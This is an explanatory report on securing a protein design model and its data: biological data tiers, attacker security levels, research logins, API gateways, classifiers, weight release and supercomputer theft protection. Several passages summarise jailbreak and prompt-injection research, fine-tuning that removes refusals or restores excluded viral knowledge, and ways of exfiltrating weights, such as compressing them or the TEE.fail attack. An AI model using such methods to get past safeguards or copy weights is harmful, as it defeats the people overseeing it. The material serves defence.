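Almost all biological data would stay at BDL-0. The host of *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with one of the proposal's originators, estimates the restricted share at 1%. The rules would cover only newly created data, and governments would lift them for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting it. A committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, with a right of appeal.

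The evidence for sorting models by their training data comes from models whose developers left some data out. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the protein model ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks when its developers excluded viral proteins from training. Evo 2, a model of genomes, performed poorly on human viruses after a similar exclusion. When some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human-infecting viruses, its predictions about such viruses improved, which suggests that a modest amount of added data can restore the lost abilities.

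The boundary between tiers is less certain. The tiers are based on the assumption that measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences, and that the tiers would need revision if these predictions became accurate enough. They also criticise older oversight rules for requiring scientists to judge what is "reasonably anticipated", yet their own definitions use the same phrase. They want an independent board to replace the phrase with specific virus families, data types and quantities. Until then, two competent reviewers could place the same dataset in different tiers.

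Carter and Butchello sort models into four risk levels. They start from misuse scenarios for each type of tool and raise the level if the model uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism. Anyone could download a level 1 model in full or use a level 2 model through a hosted service. In their examples, a large, general protein or genome model that nobody has validated in the laboratory is level 2, a narrow model that designs a virus shell for gene therapy is level 3, and a model trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new experiments is level 4.

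Researchers disagree about how strictly to sort models. Hanke and colleagues want DOE to withhold resources from models likely to create pandemic-level risks, unless a formal review finds that the benefits are greater. Even then, DOE would not release the model. Their definition of sensitive data is fairly narrow, since the data must concern both a pathogen with pandemic potential and a dangerous function. But they took the pathogen categories from a 2024 federal policy that the government later withdrew. As of December 2025, the government had not finished the replacement, according to *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025). A contract that uses the definition should therefore include it in full. Bloomfield and colleagues would extend the rules to all scientists, including those without government funding.

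*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), from the National Academies, a US advisory body, argues for looser sorting. It contends that nobody can identify in advance the data points that would teach a model to predict, say, increased virulence without also teaching it something useful, such as how to make a virus harmless for a vaccine. Developers would therefore have to exclude large amounts of data, which would hinder research. A blogger who admires the BDL proposal raised a related worry in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). The exemption for outbreaks partly addresses this worry, but somebody has to declare an outbreak significant, and it may be unclear in the first weeks whether it is.

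The disagreement is partly about how precise a restriction needs to be. The National Academies' objection is strong against attempts to pick out individual dangerous records, but weaker against restricting a small category as a whole. The ESM3 and Evo 2 results suggest that such a category can matter a great deal, though they don't show that the proposed boundaries are the right ones. For a single project, the tiers are already useful as a warning that a dataset needs expert review, but they are not yet precise enough to be the sole basis for approving one.

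### Choosing the attacker

RAND groups cyberattacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level (SL). For example, a system at SL3 should withstand attacks up to OC3. The categories form a single scale that combines funding, expertise, staff, existing access and infrastructure, and each category includes the abilities of those below it. The table follows the definitions reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

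| Level | Typical attackers | Skill and money | Time and effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 (OC1) | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Amateur skill, or skill not directed at this target | Little |
| SL2 (OC2) | Professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority work | Professional skill | Moderate, or spread over many targets |
| SL3 (OC3) | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | An organisation's money, or an insider's access | A serious effort against this target |
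| SL4 (OC4) | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | State resources | A standard operation, of a kind they can run over 100 times a year |
| SL5 (OC5) | The most capable states | The best teams and vast resources, fitted to the target | One of a handful of top priorities |

Money is a poor guide to an attacker's category at both the low and high ends of the scale. RAND describes a $180 USB cable that can take full remote control of a computer, and cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. States also reuse their tools, so one more attack costs them much less than developing the capability did. They can also wait. Most of the advanced groups RAND describes stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them.

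The levels are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists and estimated how feasible 38 kinds of attack were for each category of attacker. The experts agreed more about the three weaker categories than about states. The definitions also become more cautious at higher levels. An SL4 system can "likely" stop most standard state operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones.

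The scale needs two adjustments for a research model. RAND assumed models that take up terabytes, which makes copying easier to notice. Copying the protein model would be harder to notice, because a one-terabyte file is 71 times as large. The levels also cover only theft, so the builders still have to use their harm ratings to decide how much protection the model needs against alteration and loss.

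Any decision about which attacker to protect the model against should have a review date, because AI is increasingly helping weaker attackers, as Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

### The example worked through twice

Disclosing the public version's weights would do little harm, since others could rebuild them for about $58,000. The model is large and general, and nobody has yet tested its designs in the laboratory, so it matches Carter and Butchello's example of level 2. The most likely thief is an opportunist who finds an unprotected server. SL2 is a reasonable target, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard the measures at that level as ordinary good practice that adds little burden. If the builders publish the weights, they no longer need to protect them against theft, but they still have to protect their own copy against alteration.

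Under Carter and Butchello's risk factors, this rating could change without any attack. If the team makes some of the enzymes and they work, the model then has experimental validation, and the builders should rate it again.

The controlled version needs very little extra training. Suppose the partner supplies 500,000 measurements of proteins 300 letters long, and the model goes through them ten times:

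500,000 × 300 × 10 = 1,500,000,000 letters

6 × 7,000,000,000 × 1,500,000,000 = 6.3 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is 0.15% of the original training and costs under $100 at the same prices. But the measurements probably belong in BDL-3, and the model now resembles Carter and Butchello's example of level 4. The harm from disclosure rises from low to high for the weights and the training data, and from moderate to high for results that contain hazardous designs. The ratings for alteration and loss hardly change.

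The attackers who matter most are now terrorists with money and employees with access. RAND puts both in OC3, so SL3 is the minimum. The model's draft theft requirement covers an outsider with one stolen password and would need to cover an insider as well. If expert reviewers found that the model offered something even a state weapons programme lacked, the builders would have to consider SL4. A university probably cannot reach that level, so the builders would have to keep the controlled version at the national laboratory or leave the measurements out. They would also need to ask DOE whether the work still fits a funding call that accepts only publishable research.

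The partner's dataset needs the same level of protection as the model's weights. If the public version of the model is open to everyone, someone who steals only the dataset can use it to recreate the controlled version for less than $100.

### Rating everything high, or rating by size

Giving both versions SL4 as a precaution would burden the 2,000 researchers. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' measures for protecting AI research secrets include strict rules on international travel, remote work only from approved places, and reviews of what staff publish. Few open collaborations could work under those rules. Even SL3 involves 262 security controls and takes six to 12 months to put in place, according to RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026). Money spent guarding public sequences also can't be spent guarding the partner's measurements. Brass-Gershovich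 and colleagues accept that an organisation may set different levels for different assets, and a research project should do the same.

A project that knows what its model trained on has a better basis for rating it than size, and it should repeat the rating whenever the training data change. Anyone can measure size, and a size threshold can help a regulator decide which developers to question first. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Both versions of the protein model took about 4.2 × 10²² operations, which is below both thresholds, so neither rule would distinguish between them.

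## Controlling who uses the model, for what, and whether it is released

Security levels are based on how capable a thief the defenses can stop, but most people who could misuse the protein model will have permission to use it. Suppose a biochemist at a third university wants variants of an enzyme that keep working at 80 °C. Before she gets an answer, the system has to check who she is, whether her project entitles her to use the model, and whether her request and the model's answer are safe to pass on.

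### Proving who the researcher is

The builders could issue 2,000 passwords or use federated identity, in which one institution accepts another's confirmation of who a user is. In a federated login, the platform sends the biochemist's browser to her own university's login page. The university checks her password and a second factor, such as a code on her phone, and returns a digitally signed message with her name and affiliation. The platform verifies the signature and matches the message to an account. It never receives her password, and she can no longer log in once the university closes her account.

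The drawback is that the platform's login is only as secure as that of the most careless institution it trusts. If one university resets passwords for anyone who phones with a plausible story, an impostor can get in with a valid message from that university. Federations reduce this risk by agreeing on minimum standards. ACCESS, a US programme that gives researchers time on supercomputers, runs a login service that follows two standards from REFEDS, an international group of research federations. One covers the user information that institutions share, and the other covers how they cooperate after a security incident. The second factor should also be an explicit requirement. NASA requires one from everyone who logs in to the console of its Science Cloud, including people without a NASA badge.

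The Genesis Mission has moved towards federated login in stages. In May 2026, according to Childers, the platform admitted only people from DOE laboratories who were on an approved list. In July, FedScoop reported that single sign-on would let in users from any partner institution, including private businesses. But in September, the American Science Cloud's login list still included only DOE and its laboratories. Everyone else had to apply for a separate account with a password of at least 16 characters.

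The biochemist would therefore have an account that her university doesn't control. If she left for a company, the university would close her email and login, but the platform's operators would not know she had left unless somebody told them.

### Vetting the person and authorising the project

Proving who someone is doesn't show that they should have access. The Department of Energy said on a March 2026 slide that a "DOE-wide expert group is devising cybersecurity and user vetting plan". That plan doesn't seem to have become public since, but a procedure for requesting access has. According to the American Science Cloud, a researcher fills in a form, the request is reviewed, and the researcher gets the decision by email. The instructions don't give the criteria for the review. The researcher then asks to join a project that already holds a Genesis award, and the project's principal investigator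 (PI) or a co-PI approves or rejects the request.

Much of the judgement therefore falls to PIs. They know whether a new colleague really works on enzymes, but they can't easily check a stranger at a partner institution, and they usually want the extra help. One Genesis collaboration on nuclear energy has 32 partners, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* requires PIs to vouch that each member's ID belongs to the intended person and to ensure that no member is subject to a federal research-security prohibition, but it gives them no new way to check either.

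The National Academies compare two other methods that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has tried for controlling access to human genetic data. For NIH's dbGaP database, a committee of federal employees reviews every request, even from scientists who have asked before. Many researchers disliked having no say in the decisions. The All of Us programme mostly vets the user instead. The researcher's institution signs a contract taking responsibility for the researcher, and 1,038 institutions had signed by December 2024. The researcher takes training, passes an examination and accepts a code of conduct, then posts a public description of each study. Less sensitive data are in a "registered" tier and whole genomes are in a "controlled" tier.

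The second method suits the protein model's public version because it takes less time when there are many users. If each of the 2,000 researchers ran three studies a year and a review took half an hour, reviewing every study would take 3,000 hours a year, while reviewing each person once would take 1,000 hours in total. The controlled version will have far fewer users and can do much more harm, so the builders should review each use as well as each user.

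Authorisation then ties each person's access to a purpose. The American Science Cloud awards computing and model access to projects, and individuals get them only by joining one. Its 2025 *Webinar Q&A* describes plans to keep data of different sensitivity in separate enclaves, with each account reaching only what it is authorised to use. The biochemist's enzyme project would then not give her access to the partner's virus measurements.

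The usual failure is that people keep access they no longer need. First-phase Genesis awards last nine months, and nobody has much reason to remove accounts afterwards. If a fifth of the 2,000 researchers leave each year and PIs forget to report one departure in ten, 40 unneeded accounts accumulate each year. ACCESS and NASA both require projects to remove people who no longer qualify. A rule that depends on somebody remembering will sometimes fail, so access should expire by default on the project's end date, or after six months if that is sooner, unless the PI renews it. Argonne National Laboratory's computing facility, ALCF (2026), makes PIs responsible for renewals and for the approvals that foreign nationals need.

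### The gateway and its keys

The biochemist's request next reaches a gateway, a program that stands between users and models. It checks her key (a long secret string that her software sends with each request), finds her project, passes the request to the right model and records the cost. Since every request goes through it, the gateway is also a good place for filters and logs.

The American Science Cloud's Model Access Gateway works roughly this way. American Science Cloud's *MyAmSC* gave target dates of 13 July 2026 for a basic user portal and 1 August for a service that issues keys. FedScoop described a demonstration video that promised, "Pick your model, generate a key and you are working." The Department of Energy's *OPENCODE CLI* (2026), a setup card for a coding tool, tells users to then add the key to their shell profile, a settings file that the computer reads whenever they open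 a command window.

Programmers commonly store their access key in a shell profile because it is convenient, but a shell profile is a plain text file. Any program the user runs can read it, and people often copy such files to backups or accidentally publish them with their code. Anyone who finds the key can use it without a password or a second factor. The key may even keep working after the user's account is closed, because the gateway checks the key but not whether the user still works at the university. The builders can limit the damage by making keys expire after a day or a week, restricting each key to a single project and model, and cancelling all of a person's keys when their access ends.

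Jefferson Lab's *Obtaining API Keys* describes a gateway with several of these features. The lab ties each key to a federated identity, tracks its use, can revoke it and can cap its spending. Berkeley Lab's *API Key Request* lists a default allowance of $50 a month per user, or up to $500 with a project number and an approver's email address. Spending limits catch runaway programs and some stolen keys, but they do little against careful misuse, because $50 would buy 50,000 queries to the protein model if each cost a tenth of a cent.

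Research groups also like to share one key because then only one person has to do the paperwork. But the log can then show only that someone in a group of 12 asked for a toxin, not who. ALCF bans group accounts and the sharing of accounts or passcode tokens. An automated workflow should have its own key and a named person responsible for it.

### Safeguards on the request and the answer

Once the biochemist has access to the model, other safeguards examine what she asks for. In trained refusal, developers show a language model many examples of harmful requests and reward it for declining them, which builds refusal into the model's weights. Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that score the request, the answer or both, and block exchanges that look dangerous. Classifiers are easier to update because the operator can replace them without retraining the main model.

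The best-documented classifiers come from Anthropic, an AI company. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, used a language model to generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on those examples to screen the model's inputs and outputs. They tested the system with 10,000 artificial jailbreaks, inputs meant to get past a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

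Artificial attacks are easier to stop than attacks by determined people. When Anthropic put a version online in February 2025 and invited the public to break it, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels, and one of them had a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every forbidden question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a later design that runs a first check, which needs little computing, on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed a fortieth of the computing of the team's own baseline classifier. Anthropic, which sells the model, produced all these figures, though outsiders took part in the attacks.

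Independent results are less reassuring. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an AI system reads). They adapted their methods to each defence and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The UK's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), but some took much more effort than others. Its experts needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later.

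False refusals matter more in a laboratory than these percentages suggest. If 2,000 researchers each send 20 requests a day, a rate of 0.38% wrongly stops 152 requests daily, and a rate of 0.05% stops 20. Those rates come from general traffic, which is mostly about things like emails and code. Biologists have good reasons to ask about toxins and viruses, so their rate would probably be higher. The builders should measure that rate on real requests from their own users before switching a filter on.

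Almost all of this evidence concerns language models. It applies to the model that runs the example's agent, but the protein model reads and writes only strings of amino acids, so it cannot express a refusal. Its builders can compare requests and answers with known hazardous proteins, as DNA suppliers do with their orders. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested suppliers' screening software on computer-redesigned versions of hazardous proteins, without making any of them. The software missed many, but after updates it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. A similar filter on the protein model would be worth having, but it would still miss some dangerous designs and would recognise only hazards similar to those on its list.

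Tiered access allows strict filters without stopping legitimate work. In the example, any registered researcher could use the public version with every filter on. Someone with an approved vaccine project could ask about the relevant viruses, under closer logging. A small group could use the controlled version inside an enclave that they can't take data out of. Anthropic has a similar arrangement for vetted customers whose legitimate work its classifiers would otherwise block. Tiers clearly confine the strictest checks to a few users, but there is little evidence on how much misuse they prevent, since avoided harm is hard to count.

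### Logging, and why accounts should be hard to get

The gateway should record each request with the user, project, key, model version, answer and any decision by a safeguard. Without the model version, an investigator cannot reproduce an answer months later. The log is sensitive, so the builders should encrypt it, let only a few named reviewers open individual entries, record each time they do, and delete entries after a fixed period.

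Logs make repeated attempts risky for the attacker. Suppose each harmful request gets past the safeguards 1% of the time, and reviewers notice 5% of the failures and close the account. The attacker's chance of succeeding before losing the account is:

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

Without reviewers, a patient attacker would eventually succeed. With reviewers, an attacker who has a 17% chance of succeeding with one account has about an 84% chance with ten (1 − 0.83¹⁰). Ten accounts are easy to get on a website that requires only an email address, but it is difficult to obtain ten identities at real universities, each attached to an approved project. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that reviewers don't connect the accounts, but it shows how vetting makes an imperfect filter more useful.

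### Releasing the weights

All the controls so far depend on the builders running the model themselves. If they publish the weights, those controls no longer apply, and nobody can recall the copies. There are three main options.

| | Open release | Access through a service | Release to vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model | Anyone | Account holders | People who sign an agreement |
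| Filters and logs | Users can leave them out | The operator keeps them in place | Users can leave them out, though the agreement may forbid it |
| Withdrawing access | Impossible | Immediate | Depends on users deleting their copies |
| Checking by other scientists | Full | Only through queries | Full, for those with a copy |
| Privacy of queries | Private to the user | The operator can read them | Private to the user |
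| Cost after the award ends | Almost none | Somebody must keep paying | Somebody must handle applications |

Releasing a hazardous model to vetted users is closer to releasing it openly than to keeping it private, because the weights can leak. Meta gave its LLaMA language model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had put the weights on a public website. If 200 laboratories hold the 14 GB file and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Vetted release suits a model whose builders could tolerate a leak but want to know who has the model or to exclude commercial use.

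There is a strong case for open release when the public has paid for the work. Other scientists can inspect the model for errors, repeat a result years later and adapt the model to problems its builders never considered. A laboratory with little money can use it without asking permission. If the model is available only as a hosted service, the operator may change it without users noticing, and the service can close when its award ends. In May 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, without its code, and offered it through a website with limits on use. Many scientists objected that they could not check the work. In November the company released the code and let academics apply for the weights, but other groups had already begun to publish open models of similar design.

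The National Academies point out, however, that data can have access controls and still meet the usual standards for good scientific sharing, which require data to be findable and reusable. All of Us goes further by letting researchers build a model inside its own system but not take it out. The National Academies consider this a poor general template for biological data because it restricts AI development so heavily, but a useful example of how to enclose a project that needs it. The controlled version of the protein model needs this kind of enclosure.

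### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Deciding whether to release a model would be easier if a safeguard remained in the weights after release. Users can remove a model's trained refusals by training it further, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has less to uncover if the model never learned the dangerous material. Researchers have tested this idea on language models and DNA models, with rather different results.

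In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, almost the same number as the protein model. They trained some on the full text collection and others on a version without documents on biological threats. To filter the text, they flagged suspicious documents with a list of key terms, then ran most of those through a classifier. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated tests, but much worse on questions about biological threats.

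The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted over ten times more of this fine-tuning than models with earlier safeguards added after training. That is a real improvement, but the test was small by an attacker's standards. By the rule of thumb for training costs, it needed:

6 × 6,900,000,000 × 300,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

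Training on 300 million tokens costs about $17 in computing at the prices assumed for the protein model. Suitable text and the skill to choose it are scarcer than computing, so the filtered models' resistance to that much training is weak evidence that they would resist a group with the text, the skill and a larger budget. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and an agent with a search tool could find such information itself.

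Evo 2, the genome model that did poorly on human viruses, was developed by the Arc Institute and partner institutions. Before publishing its weights, they excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested whether fine-tuning could undo the effect of this exclusion. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans and, for comparison, another on viruses that infect bacteria. The first copy became better than both the original model and the comparison copy at predicting sequences from human viruses that were not in its training data.

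Fine-tuning also restored some ability to recognise mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, although the new training data did not include that virus. The model scored 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so this particular ability would be of little practical use. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei et al., 2025) likewise found that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, and that the model contained useful signals about viruses before any fine-tuning.

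The difference may arise because a filtered language model lacks specific facts that an attacker then has to supply, while a genome or protein model learns general patterns from all of life, many of which also hold for viruses. If so, excluding viral proteins will protect the protein model less well than the *Deep Ignorance* results suggest. The builders should still exclude them, because an enzyme-design project loses little without them and the exclusion removes the easiest route to misuse. But they should not treat the exclusion as a reason to release a model that would be dangerous if someone added the data back.

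### Can guardrails stop a sophisticated user?

Eric Rescorla, a security engineer who edited the current version of the main protocol for encrypting web traffic, argues that it is "not practical to prevent model misuse by sophisticated users" (Rescorla 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, working draft, July). People can phrase a request in endless ways, and a model may answer the same request differently each time, so neither training nor filtering can stop all misuse. He cites researchers who got past the safeguards of many models by putting harmful requests into verse.

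Rescorla's main argument is that a user who can't get past a hosted model's safeguards can download an open model instead, leave out the filters and reverse the trained refusal with little loss of ability. Versions with the refusals already removed are widely available, so well-funded attackers can use AI even if they have no expertise in it. At worst, they have to supply their own computers and accept results slightly behind the best. Since nobody can withdraw a released model, the abilities open to attackers only grow. He concludes that governments should concentrate on the later stages of misuse, where harm happens.

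The AI Security Institute broke every system it tested, which supports Rescorla's doubts that guardrails can prevent misuse. The testing also supports using guardrails to make misuse harder. Seven hours of expert work would not deter an intelligence agency, but many less capable people would give up or make mistakes that reviewers notice. Rescorla himself calls guardrails "modestly effective" for hosted models and does not argue that operators should abandon them.

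How much it helps to restrict a model depends on whether attackers have alternatives. Good open substitutes exist for the language model behind the example's agent, so its safeguards will mostly stop novices and careless users. The protein model's public version is similar, because a capable group could rebuild it for about $58,000. But the controlled version's added ability comes from unpublished measurements, so an attacker who fails to get access has no equivalent to download. Limiting access is therefore most valuable for the model that could do the most harm, provided that the builders keep both the weights and the partner's data private.

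Rescorla's advice about later stages applies to all three models. For a protein design, the important later stage is the DNA order, where screening works no matter which model produced the sequence.

The builders can first offer the public version as a service, because they can publish the weights later but can't take them back once published. During the first months, they can run the capability evaluation and compare the model with existing open tools. If it adds nothing dangerous, even after fine-tuning, they should publish the weights, since a permanent gateway would inconvenience 2,000 researchers and protect very little. The controlled version should stay behind the gateway, but the team can still publish its methods, test results and any findings that reviewers clear, and let outside scientists check the model inside the enclave.

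## Keeping the model weights from being stolen

The gateway's logins and filters protect the protein model only from people who use the gateway. Someone who copies the 14 GB file from a disk, a backup or a running job bypasses them all. The builders therefore need to know everywhere the file exists and every way a copy could get out.

### Where the weights are on a supercomputer

A supercomputer consists of many computers, called nodes, that share fast networks and storage. NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024) divides it into four zones. The access zone contains the login nodes, web portals and data transfer nodes, and is the only zone with a direct connection to the outside. The management zone runs the system and includes the scheduler, which decides whose job runs on which nodes. The computing zone does the calculations, and the data storage zone holds the files.

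Suppose the university sends the model to the national laboratory for more training. The file arrives at a transfer node, which writes it to the parallel file system, a large group of disks that can supply data to thousands of nodes at once. A researcher logs in and asks the scheduler for computing time. The assigned nodes load the weights into the memory of their accelerators, the chips that do most AI calculations. During training, the job regularly saves checkpoints, snapshots from which it can restart after a failure. Each checkpoint contains a full set of weights. If the team keeps 20 checkpoints, a working copy at each institution and another in a commercial cloud, it has 23 files to protect, and a thief could get a full set of weights from any one of them.

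The way supercomputer centres manage storage encourages researchers to make more copies of the weights. Many centres delete old files from the fast file system to stop it slowing down, and NIST notes that they often don't back up users' data because there is too much of it. Researchers then have to keep their own copies, perhaps on a group's server or a laptop. The builders can reduce this copying by providing a protected archive and listing the only machines allowed to hold copies.

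When a copy of the weights is stored in the cloud, the cloud company and the model's builders share responsibility for securing it. The cloud company usually secures the building and the hardware, while the builders secure the operating system and everything that runs on it. If someone leaves the folder containing the weights open to the internet, that is normally the builders' mistake.

### The protection each zone needs

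| Zone | What it has to do with the weights | How a thief could get them | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Copies pass through transfer nodes | A stolen login | A second factor, and a list of approved destinations |
| Management | The scheduler acts on behalf of every user | A stolen administrator account | A separate network, and detailed logs |
| Computing | Accelerators hold the weights during a job | Data left in memory for the next user | Clearing the accelerators between jobs |
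| Data storage | Disks hold the weights and checkpoints | An unauthorised machine that connects to the file system | Connections only from inside the system, and separate keys for each group |

Storage needs the most attention. A supercomputer's file system generally relies on the machines connected to it to enforce permissions, so an attacker who connects their own machine can read everything. NIST also warns that full administrative control of one compute node may give control of every node, depending on the configuration. A software fault that gives one user such control could expose the weights of every project on the machine.

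Smaller leaks are easier to prevent. Users of a login node can often see one another's commands, so nobody should type a decryption key as part of a command. Accelerators may still hold part of a model after a job ends. NIST recommends clearing them, although this takes time that other jobs could use. The builders can also book whole nodes so no other project shares the hardware while the model runs.

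NIST released the final version of its security overlay for supercomputers in May 2026. In it, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) start from the moderate baseline and adapt 60 controls. The earlier draft, *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), shows how the controls differ by zone. Users may reach only the compute nodes the scheduler has assigned them, and administrators enter the management zone by a separate route.

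The draft's advice on logging needs an exception for valuable weights. It prioritizes detailed logs in the management zone, then the access zone, and puts storage and computing last because logging everything there would slow the machine. But a thief who reads the weights file leaves traces mainly in storage. The builders should ask the laboratory to log every attempt to open the folder containing the weights, which adds little load because the folder holds so few files.

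### The 2020 break-ins and the criticism of Genesis

In May 2020, attackers broke into research supercomputers in several European countries. The University of Edinburgh closed ARCHER, then the UK's national academic supercomputer, to users after an attack on the login nodes. The Swiss national centre and centres in Jülich, Stuttgart and near Munich also shut down machines or disconnected them. The security team of EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, reported that attackers were moving between sites with stolen credentials for SSH, the standard tool for remote login. At some sites they used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

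Researchers often have accounts at several centres, and a key stored on a machine at one centre may also work at another. The attackers could therefore use a key stolen from one centre to log in to the next without breaking through its defences. Those who mined cryptocurrency wanted processor time, but a stolen login also gives access to every file its owner can read. When ARCHER reopened, users needed both a new SSH key and a new password.

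The Genesis platform links its sites more closely than those centres did. In *The Genesis Mission has a security problem* (June 2026), Ian Lee argued that the laboratories' supercomputers were never designed for such outside connections. He writes that for decades they were isolated machines with a small group of vetted users, and their operators put speed first. Genesis adds commercial clouds, autonomous agents and many more simultaneous users. Lee thinks federated identity is almost entirely unsolved on federal supercomputers, and that most centres lack the data and analysts to notice when a user's behaviour becomes suspicious. He wants them to fund that monitoring and involve security specialists in the design from the start.

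Lee is a director at ShorePoint, a company that sells cybersecurity services to federal agencies and could profit from the spending he recommends. He also knows the subject well, having co-written NIST's overlay, which lists him under both Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and ShorePoint. His historical account fits the weapons laboratories' classified machines better than DOE's open-science centres, which have let outside researchers log in remotely for decades. But the European centres also had long experience with remote users, and credentials stolen at one centre were still used to break into others.

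Some of his argument has support elsewhere. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft from July, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) conclude that established security standards for AI data centres are lacking. Guo and Lee worked together on the overlay, so their opinions are not fully independent. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that as the laboratories become harder to attack, spies will turn to their less secure partners. It cites Silk Typhoon, a group linked to China that has used stolen API keys and cloud accounts to collect data. In the example project, the less secure partner is probably the university, which is a good reason to keep the controlled version only at the laboratory.

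DOE has described its approach publicly only in general terms, mainly through the common identity rules, the promised plan for cybersecurity and user vetting, and the director's claim that red and blue teams took part from the first day. If that claim is true, security specialists joined earlier than Lee fears. DOE doesn't seem to have published what each laboratory monitors or how quickly laboratories tell each other about a stolen account, so outsiders can't judge whether his complaint about monitoring is right. A project can ask for both details in its agreement with the laboratory.

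### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption at rest scrambles a file on disk so that nobody can read it without a key. It protects the weights if someone steals a disk or finds an old backup. RAND lists encrypting the weights and restricting access by role among the basic controls for AI developers.

How well encryption protects the weights depends largely on who can use the key. If one key encrypts the whole file system, the system decrypts files automatically for anyone whose login has permission, including a thief with a stolen login. NIST therefore recommends separate keys for users or groups where possible, so that even an administrator cannot read a project's files. But a node has to decrypt the weights into memory to run the model, and an administrator who controls the node may be able to copy them from there.

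Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by keeping data encrypted outside a protected area of the chip or its memory. It works in four steps:

1. The processor sets up a protected area that the operating system and the administrators cannot read.
2. It calculates a digital fingerprint of the software in that area and signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the chip.
3. A separate key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the version the builders approved. This check is called attestation.
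4. If both are correct, the server sends the decryption key, and the weights are decrypted only inside the protected area.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish two uses of the technique when running AI models. It can hide users' data from the company that runs the service, or hide the model from the owner of the computers. The protein project would benefit from both, because its researchers send unpublished ideas and its model runs on shared computers.

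If the approved program has a fault that lets a user download the weights, it will still pass attestation and receive the key. The technique is also vulnerable to attackers with physical access to the machine. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with less than $1,000 of equipment. They extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems, which would let an attacker make an unprotected machine pass attestation. Chip makers generally do not promise that the technique will stop such physical attacks, so the builders still need locked rooms and trustworthy staff.

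Many supercomputers also lack the hardware for confidential computing. Nvidia introduced it for its accelerators with the H100, but Perlmutter, the supercomputer at Berkeley, uses the older A100. In large jobs, nodes also read one another's memory directly for speed, which may bypass the operating system's protections. The protein model can avoid this problem because, at 14 GB, it fits on one modern accelerator. Its builders could run the controlled version on a single protected server and use the supercomputer only for training.

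### How long a copy takes to leave

If these defences fail, the builders can still limit egress, the flow of data out of the system. At 10 gigabits per second the whole file is gone in about 11 seconds, but a limit of 1 GB a day would stretch that to 14 days. Two weeks may be long enough for someone to notice. But a thief can shrink the file first by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which usually costs a model only a little accuracy:

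7,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 3.5 GB

With a limit of 1 GB a day, the smaller copy would leave in three and a half days. That limit would therefore fail the example's theft requirement that no copy leave during a test of five working days.

The builders can set a much lower limit if they first work out how much data needs to leave. Suppose 50 approved researchers each send the controlled version 20 requests a day, and each answer is a protein of 300 letters at one byte per letter:

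50 × 20 × 300 bytes = 300,000 bytes, or 0.3 MB a day

A limit of 1 MB a day leaves room for busy days.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (14 GB) | Compressed copy (3.5 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 11 seconds | 3 seconds |
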